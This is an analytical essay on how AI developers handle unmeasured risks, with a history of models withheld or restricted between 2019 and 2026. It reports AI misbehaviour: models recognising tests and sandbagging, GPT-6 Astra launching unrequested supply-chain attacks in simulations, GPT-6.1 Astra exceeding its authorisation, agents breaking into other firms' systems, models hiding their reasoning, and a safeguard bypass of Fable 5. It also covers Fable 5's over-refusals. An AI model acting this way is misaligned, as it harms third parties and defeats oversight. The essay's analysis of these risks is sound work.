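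### Acting before anyone has proved the danger

In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring itself to show that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, so it would have to treat the model as dangerous if the evidence was inconclusive. It did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, adding stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

OpenAI made a similar decision about its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities. By 1 September, it had run more tests and believed that the model met the Critical threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. The early classification let the company strengthen its precautions while still collecting evidence.

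These are precautionary decisions with a moderate remedy, much like offering the flaw-finder as a hosted service instead of publishing it.

No finite set of tests can rule out a danger completely. In practice, a company treats a danger as ruled out when a model fails tasks that a dangerous model would have to pass. As models improve, they pass more of these tasks, so the company has to classify more models as possibly dangerous. The classification then distinguishes less between models, and the decision to release depends more on the safeguards.

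OpenAI also has a rule that can exclude a danger from tracking because it cannot be measured. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability makes sense for setting a test threshold, but it is a poor guide to which dangers matter. The Decoder reports that OpenAI puts some less understood dangers in separate Research Categories, for which it is still developing threat models and tests. These dangers may be just as serious, but they have no threshold that would trigger safeguards.

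The 2025 revision also dropped persuasion from the tracked dangers because OpenAI judged that it did not fit the criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of AI persuasion but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. The first version set a Critical threshold for a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model would be dangerous even if nobody had a good test for that ability.

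### A threshold that is hard to recognise

Anthropic has had particular trouble with its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The company considers the threshold met if it sees capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

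Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it might imminently meet this threshold. The company also admitted that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that three days later the research group METR, after examining the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This differs slightly from the comparison in the policy, because AI may already have been contributing to the research a year earlier.

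*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

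Relying on expectations is reasonable when measurements arrive too late to be useful. But Anthropic also revised its definition of this threshold in April and July 2026. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research while overall progress stayed constant or slowed. It reasoned, sensibly, that such a trend might continue without accelerating. Even so, a company is not tightly bound by a limit that it can redefine as it gets close.

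### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers use safety cases when they can't simply measure how often a system will fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It claims that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that the company doesn't know about. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

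Words like these can cover a wide range. If "very unlikely" meant a 0.1% to 5% chance that the misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" meant a 50% to 70% chance that the precautions would contain it, the chance that it exists and the precautions fail would be between 0.03% and 2.5%. The higher figure is more than 80 times the lower one, and a reader could accept the whole argument without knowing which is closer to the truth.

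Anthropic supports the claim about misalignment with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with models that researchers deliberately trained badly, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Together they are stronger than any one alone, unless they share a flaw. The company acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the results for it and its predecessors may be misleading.

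The person deciding may also not understand an argument that is good on paper. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern for two reasons. Companies are under pressure to decide quickly, and they increasingly use AI to write documents that can look coherent even if no human understands the system. Anthropic's August report, for example, includes a review by the company's own model, Claude, of the risk assessment.

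Barrett and colleagues propose that decision makers should have to demonstrate their understanding of the decision, the way they have framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument for the system's safety. They would have to explain each of these, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

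They tried the method on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, and on the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system's design as well as the argument. This is encouraging, but they ran the trials themselves and never tried their tests of understanding on anyone. The method also can't supply missing evidence. A decision maker may understand that nobody knows the probability of a disaster and still have to decide how much risk to accept.

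### Benefits and competitors

Proportionality enters Anthropic's policy openly. Each Risk Report must explain whether the company believes the benefits to the world justify the risks, and why. Anthropic says that it aims for benefits that exceed costs. If that is the whole requirement, it is the same as deciding by expected value, and it is weaker than requiring the good to be substantially greater than the harm to outsiders. (When the company describes its approach to governance as "proportional", as in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it seems to mean that safeguards should match the danger.)

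Anthropic may also count its ability to contribute to safety research and public policy as a benefit of staying at the frontier. This benefit could be real, but it is hard to measure, and the company has an interest in estimating it generously.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, whatever other companies did. It dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy, arguing that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now recommends strict standards for the whole industry but promises to delay its own work only in certain situations. Some of these promises concern models that meet its threshold for accelerating AI research.

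| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
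| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three, and it may well describe the usual situation. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and in late 2026 it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

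Under the 2024 rule, uncertainty about Anthropic's own model was a reason for more caution. The new commitments impose a duty to delay only if the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so the duty does not apply when it is uncertain about them. But if a comparison with other companies' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust that oversees the company must both approve the Risk Report.

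*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

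OpenAI's framework may soon change. On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by December.

### No agreed limit on acceptable risk

In established risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses a particular danger. It then compares the risk it finds with that limit and adds safeguards until the risk is low enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds unresolved problems at every stage of this process, including how to set the criteria and how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It also reports that scientists lack a stable consensus and that some of the AI industry's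 new safety practices may undermine established ones. Most organisations also don't systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems.

Civil aviation regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than roughly once per billion flight hours, and manufacturers can support such a figure with component tests and a long record of flights. AI companies have no comparable limit, and even if they adopted one, they couldn't show that a model met it.

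When AI developers can't measure risk, they describe their standards for release with phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" and "strong argument". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. Anthropic concedes a similar point about its own recommendations, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

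Newman and colleagues would take the choice of limits away from the companies. They point out that food and drug manufacturers don't decide alone whether their products are safe. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds, with a margin of safety for uncertainty. In November 2026, Amodei made a compatible proposal to let regulators block the training or release of a model if they judged its risks unacceptable. Either change would remove a conflict of interest, but regulators would still have to decide what counts as unacceptable.

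### Häggström's argument

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a gap in an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks AI companies have even more reason for restraint when they release a model that might take control from humans or kill everyone. Far more lives are at stake, nobody knows the probability, and the companies haven't asked the people they endanger.

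He wouldn't object to a model with one chance in 10³⁰ of ending civilisation, since crossing a street is probably more likely to start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 8,000. He gives that figure great weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

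The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development. He put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release. If one company may take a 2% risk with its next model, it may presumably do so again with the one after, and so may its competitors. The chance of extinction after 35 such releases is

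$$1-0.98^{35}\approx 51\%$$

| Number of releases | Total risk at 2% each | Risk per release that keeps the total at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | about 18% | about 0.2% |
| 35 | about 51% | about 0.058% |
| 100 | about 87% | about 0.02% |

The calculation assumes that each release carries a 2% risk given that everyone has survived the earlier ones, which doesn't require the releases to be independent. They may all be safe or dangerous for the same reason. If a safe release is therefore good evidence that the next will be safe too, the later risks are below 2% and the total is smaller. But a rule that permits 2% every time would still allow developers to make each model more powerful until its risk reached 2% again.

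Aaronson applied his figure to AI development as a whole, so this objection counts only against careless use of it. Still, no company can work out its own allowance without knowing how many other releases there will be and how dangerous they are.

### Consent

Häggström also objects that the companies impose this risk without permission. But he accepts that the medical rule of informed consent is hard to apply here. Giving everybody a veto would prevent any large project, but without a veto some people will bear risks they never agreed to. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

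OpenAI has accepted part of the demand for collective consent. In a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it wrote that any move to AI that improves itself without human involvement must depend on "informed democratic choices". But an election in the United States wouldn't give consent on behalf of people elsewhere, who would face the same danger. Patients who might benefit from faster medical research could also complain that nobody asked them about a delay. Collective consent would make a decision more legitimate without making the risk proportionate.

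### The limits of testing

Häggström has three main objections to the tests that companies rely on. The tests can't cover every situation a model will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model that can recognise a test may hide what it can do. Testers also have to use a model before they know whether it is safe, which is dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people.

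He concludes that testing is circular and, strictly speaking, useless, because it works only if the model isn't already deceiving the testers. That goes too far, since a test that can't prove a model safe can still prove it dangerous, as OpenAI believes its tests of Astra did. A developer can also check for deception in other ways, such as studying the model's internal workings. His objection is a better argument against treating a good test result as enough for release. He notes that OpenAI lists sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, among the dangers it still has to learn how to test for.

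### Replies to Häggström

Aaronson accepts a 2% risk from AI because other dangers might destroy humanity anyway, and AI might save us from them. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has a 10% chance of extinction without advanced AI. If AI reduced the danger from other causes to 7% but added a 2% risk of its own, the total would fall to about 9%. If AI reduced the other dangers only to 9%, the total would rise to nearly 11%. The argument is sound in principle, but it also relies on the probability of extinction without AI and the probability of extinction from other causes with AI, and nobody can measure either.

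It also compares AI with no AI, when the real alternative is often to develop it more slowly. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to around 6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. No existing method could detect a change that small, so neither these gains nor the risk alone can show whether the companies should hurry or wait.

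Critics can also dispute the probabilities. Häggström thinks the present risk is well into double digits, but he admits nobody has a reliable estimate. Amodei doesn't seem much more optimistic. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% in September 2025. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice throw.

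He is right that the probability isn't fixed, and this is a good reason to spend money on safeguards. Developers still have to decide whether to release a particular model with the safeguards it has. If better choices could greatly reduce the danger, that also strengthens the case for making them before the release.

Häggström's conclusion doesn't depend on his own estimate, because he puts the burden of proof on developers and argues that they haven't shown the risk is small. This standard might forbid every model, since nobody can prove that a new system has less than a 0.058% chance of causing extinction. But a developer can make a fairly good case for a weak model by showing that it lacks the abilities needed to do so much damage. As models acquire those abilities, this defence weakens, and the developer has to rely on claims about safeguards and the model's goals, which are much harder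 to test.

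## AI systems withheld or restricted, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, several developers that couldn't show a model was safe have kept it from some or all of the public, and in June 2026 the American government forced one to do so. In most cases someone had measured something worrying about the model, but not how much harm a general release would cause.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in fluent English, but published only a small version. It withheld the largest version until November because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive writing on a large scale.

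When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, it had samples of the model's writing but no estimate of how much abuse would follow a release. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Over the next nine months, outside researchers studied how credible readers found the text, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a reproduction of the full model, so withholding it gave little protection after that. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

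Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to attract attention. The model was weak by present standards, and its release led to no known disaster, so the fear was probably too great. But delaying the release did fairly little harm, and OpenAI learned something from it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model is general-purpose but unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programmer Willison quotes the company's announcement that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic hoped to offer other models of the same class to everyone eventually, but first wanted safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company published a 244-page description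 of the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling.

Selected partners received access through Project Glasswing, a programme to repair important software before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic offered to cover the first $100 million of the costs, according to the military news site Sandboxx. On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to a copy of its home page that Robelk posted in *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops*.

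Much of the evidence of danger came from Anthropic, which claimed that Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, independently found the model's abilities unusual. Landolt and colleagues report that, in the institute's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion with many steps. A simulation may lack the staff who would notice an intruder in a real company, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

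### Mozilla's 271 repairs

Mozilla's account, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), is evidence of what restricted access can achieve. Mozilla first searched its Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and fixed 22 security flaws in version 148. It then searched with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 in version 150.

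Mozilla may have searched longer or in different parts of the program the second time, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. We also don't know how many attacks the repairs prevented, since criminals might never have found most of the flaws. But Mozilla did remove real flaws before the public could use the model to look for them.

If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, Mozilla could have made the same search, but attackers could have searched the same code at the same time. The restriction's only benefit in this case was therefore any head start it gave Mozilla. Withholding the model from everyone would probably have left many of the 271 flaws in place, so Mozilla's result is also evidence against doing that.

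TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as writing that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." One browser can't show that this is true for defenders in general, because Firefox has a skilled security team and usually updates itself, whereas a hospital may run old software that nobody maintains.

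### From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

Anthropic explains that the safeguards had improved. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch. Anthropic also released Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to a small number of Glasswing partners. In September, Fable 5.1 became generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and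 safeguards* (2026).

So Anthropic withheld models of this class from the public for about two months, and still restricts the versions with fewer safeguards.

### Who suspended Fable 5, and why

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone three days after the launch. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that this was a response to a US Commerce Department order, in a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department used its powers over exports that affect national security to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all of them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

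The letter did not detail the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later said that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

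Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check it.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, about nineteen days after it had become unavailable. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the safeguards would work against other techniques.

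Officials did not have the results of Anthropic's comparison when they acted. They knew of one way around the safeguards and could reasonably ask whether it led to others. A short pause to find out would have had some option value. But an order against foreigners was a strange remedy for a bypass that Americans could use just as well, and it also deprived everyone of the model's harmless uses. Officials could perhaps have asked Anthropic to block searches for software flaws while they investigated.

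The new classifier also made false alarms more common. To keep a margin between what users can reach and what would be dangerous, Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, or roughly 500 harmless requests for each harmful one. Blocking that many is worthwhile if the harmful requests could disable a power grid, but not if they would only reveal what a weaker model would reveal anyway.

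Anthropic has proposed that companies and governments judge such cases by scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can discover it. The scores wouldn't give the probability of a disaster, but they might have shown sooner that the Amazon technique was a minor problem.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

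OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 3 September, it began releasing the model in a form that refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers would receive the full functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to widen that access gradually.

The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyberattack classifiers switched off, to see whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), in 29.2% of simulated runs Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, without being asked to. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

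The higher rate has at least two possible explanations. Astra may have been more prone to exceed its instructions, or it may have attempted such attacks as often as the older model but succeeded more often. Either would be a reason for care, but more training in restraint would mainly address the first. The result is also weak evidence of how often the public version would behave this way, because that version runs with its classifiers on.

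In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

This reason for withholding differs from the reason for withholding Astra's cyber functions. A trustworthy customer can safely use a powerful hacking tool that does what he asks, but his good intentions don't help much if it also attacks targets he didn't choose. Selecting users carefully is therefore a better remedy for dangerous abilities than for a model that exceeds its instructions.

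### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described it as a model for programming, office work and cyber defence. Google said it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were members of its Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners its most advanced cyber defence tools.

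Google had already given its reasons in July, when it restricted a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google DeepMind (2026) said that both defenders and attackers could use the technology, and that restricting access would give defenders a head start. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks applicants' backgrounds. Members may give access only to their own security teams, must track how employees use the models, and may not pass the models on.

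Google restricted Argon for about two weeks, then opened it to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on 13 October. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google had continued testing the model during the restriction, and that users of the free service still had no access. Vetted defenders could use a version with specialised cyber abilities, and Google planned to admit hundreds more organisations to the programme, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

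It is hard to tell how much of this was a safety measure. Companies often try a product on a few customers before selling it widely, and Digital Trends notes that Google had always planned for paying customers to be among the first to get the model. Excluding free users looks more like a business decision, since a criminal can afford a subscription. The restriction on the cyber version is easier to explain as a safety measure.

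### Models that stay inside the company

By November some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their employers' newest models could ever be released safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, bases this on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were hard or even impossible to contain in some tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

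A model can bring some benefits to people who can't use it. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Mathematicians can check and use a published proof without access to the model, but someone who wants the model's help with her own work gains much less.

Keeping a model inside a company also doesn't prevent all the harm it might do. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and Mills attributes some of the most serious incidents to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

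The same may be true of the flaw-finder, for which withholding has so far had a value of zero. Suppose *p* is 5%, and a tool of the dangerous kind has a 10% chance of setting off its chain of failures while the developer's own engineers use it. The expected loss is then

$$0.05\times0.1\times20{,}000=100$$

If all of this risk comes from tests before she decides on release, it counts against building and testing the tool but doesn't affect which form of release is best. If the engineers keep using the tool after she withholds it, some of the risk continues, and she has to count that against withholding it.

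### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December, the Chinese company DeepSeek, well known for models that anyone could download, set conditions for publishing the weights of its most capable future models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the policy as a risk management framework. DeepSeek may withhold a model's weights if it cannot demonstrate a margin of safety against serious dangers, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

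DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each danger, DeepSeek will sort models into three levels, with stricter requirements as a model's abilities approach those of the most advanced models. It will judge hosted access and downloads separately, so it may offer a model on its website without publishing the weights. Before publishing weights, it plans to test the model without the protections of its online service, because anyone could run a downloaded copy without them.

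Under such a rule, DeepSeek's failure to measure a danger could be enough to keep a model's weights private. But the company had not named any model it would withhold. The policy's strictness will depend on the margin of safety the company accepts.

### How often an unmeasured danger was enough

The grounds for these decisions fall into three groups: abilities that somebody had measured, failed alignment tests, and effects that nobody could estimate.

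| System | Restriction | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Nine months, from the general public | Misuse that nobody could estimate |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About two months until a public model of its class | Measured ability to find and exploit flaws |
| Claude Fable 5 | About nineteen days, officially for foreigners but in practice for everyone | A demonstrated way around its safeguards |
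| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | From September, for all but selected testers | Measured ability to attack computer systems |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release cancelled | Failed alignment tests |
| Gemini 4 Argon | About two weeks, from the general public | Dual-use abilities and unfinished tests |

Fable 5 fits the first group best, because the Amazon researchers had demonstrated what the model would do. Argon is harder to place. If Google delayed it mainly because the tests weren't finished, the decision was based largely on what the company didn't yet know, but the delay lasted only two weeks.

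GPT-2 is therefore the only one of the six cases in which effects that nobody could estimate were clearly the sole reason for the decision. Even then, OpenAI withheld the model only temporarily and studied it in the meantime.

The 2026 decisions also involved effects that nobody could estimate. The British institute's simulation showed that Mythos Preview could carry out an intrusion, but not how many people would use it for one or how much damage they would do. Developers who restricted such models knew what the models could do but had to guess at the consequences. They were like someone whose engineers have seen the flaw-finder start a small chain of failures on an isolated network. She has evidence that such failures can happen, but still has no useful estimate of *p*.

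Six cases are too few to show a reliable pattern, and they include only decisions that became public. A company that abandons a project because of a vague worry may never announce it. Companies also have a reason to emphasise test results when they explain their decisions, because a decision is easier to defend if it rests on a measured danger rather than a fear.

### Marketing and commercial advantage

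Some critics thought that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to make it sound impressive. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate between people who expected a new era of AI hacking and people who saw hype about a fairly ordinary advance. Anthropic's best answer is that Mozilla repaired the flaws the model found, and the British institute watched it complete an intrusion that no earlier model had completed. This outside evidence shows that the danger was more than an advertising claim, though a company can sincerely believe a warning and still welcome the publicity.

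Sandboxx points out that once Anthropic's $100 million runs out, companies will probably have to pay for Mythos to protect themselves from Mythos, and compares this to "veiled and subsidized extortion". The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an extortionist threatens his victims, while Anthropic was trying to keep attackers away from the model. Sandboxx also presumes that the company acted in good faith. But Anthropic built the tool that made the repairs urgent, and it stood to gain customers from them.

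The power to choose partners is a more serious concern. An organisation left out of such a programme has to wait while its competitors repair their software, and it may never learn why it was excluded. When Google restricted Flash Cyber, it published neither its criteria for selecting users nor a date for general release, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. Google could publish general criteria and give rejected applicants a way to appeal, while withholding any details of its checks that would help attackers gain access.

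### Too little caution and too much

The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit before safety. Several politicians took up their complaint. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. Neera Tanden, a former White House adviser, argued that nobody should release technology they can't control.

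OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The delays make these answers more credible, but outsiders can't judge whether they were long enough without seeing the test results. The employees' warnings are hard to check for the same reason, and also because Mills doesn't name the employees. They have seen models that the public hasn't, which is a good reason to let independent testers examine those models too.

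Anthropic made the opposite complaint about the government's order, arguing that if one narrow bypass were grounds for recalling a model, hardly any company could release a new one, because perfect resistance to bypasses probably isn't possible yet. That is a good objection to the standard the government seemed to be applying. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent procedure set out in law. After the controls ended, it promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce.

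Users had also complained about too much caution, because Fable 5 refused many reasonable requests. Anthropic conceded this, but argued that stricter blocking in one field allowed it to offer the model's other abilities to everyone. This is better than no access for someone who writes novels or analyses contracts, but a security engineer at a small firm outside the partner programmes has more reason to object.

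### When no disaster follows

If a developer withholds a model and nothing terrible happens, the outcome does not show whether the danger was real, because the developer and its critics both expected that outcome. Critics may still conclude that the danger was imaginary, and the developer may still conclude that withholding the model worked, but the outcome supports neither conclusion.

As an example with invented figures, suppose people think a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. A dangerous model has an 80% chance of causing a disaster within a year of general release, but only a 5% chance if the developer restricts it. A harmless model causes no disaster either way.

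| What happens | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before anything happens | 50% |
| A quiet year after restricting it | about 49% |
| A quiet year after general release | about 17% |

A year without incident after general release is much better evidence that the model is harmless than a year without incident under restriction, which hardly changes the estimate. But to get that evidence, people have to accept a 40% chance of disaster.

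The lack of serious misuse after November 2019, when anyone could download the full GPT-2 model, was evidence that the original fears had been exaggerated. GPT-2's record in the nine months before is weaker evidence because the full model was not yet public. The later record still doesn't show that OpenAI should have released everything in February 2019, when it didn't have that evidence.

The absence of a disaster after Fable 5's release is weaker evidence about whether releasing Mythos Preview would have been safe. Fable 5 had safeguards against cyberattacks, and by June defenders had repaired some of the software that attackers might have targeted. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April might therefore have caused serious harm even if Fable 5 never does. An attack may also go unnoticed for months.

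To help settle the dispute, researchers could check how many of the 271 flaws in Firefox other people found independently, and how soon. If attackers were about to find many of them with tools they already had, repairing them quickly was valuable, but keeping Mythos Preview from the public protected Firefox less than it seemed to. If nobody else was close to finding them, the restriction may have mattered more. Researchers could also compare attacks on Glasswing's partners with attacks on similar organisations outside the programme, although the partners probably had better security to begin with.
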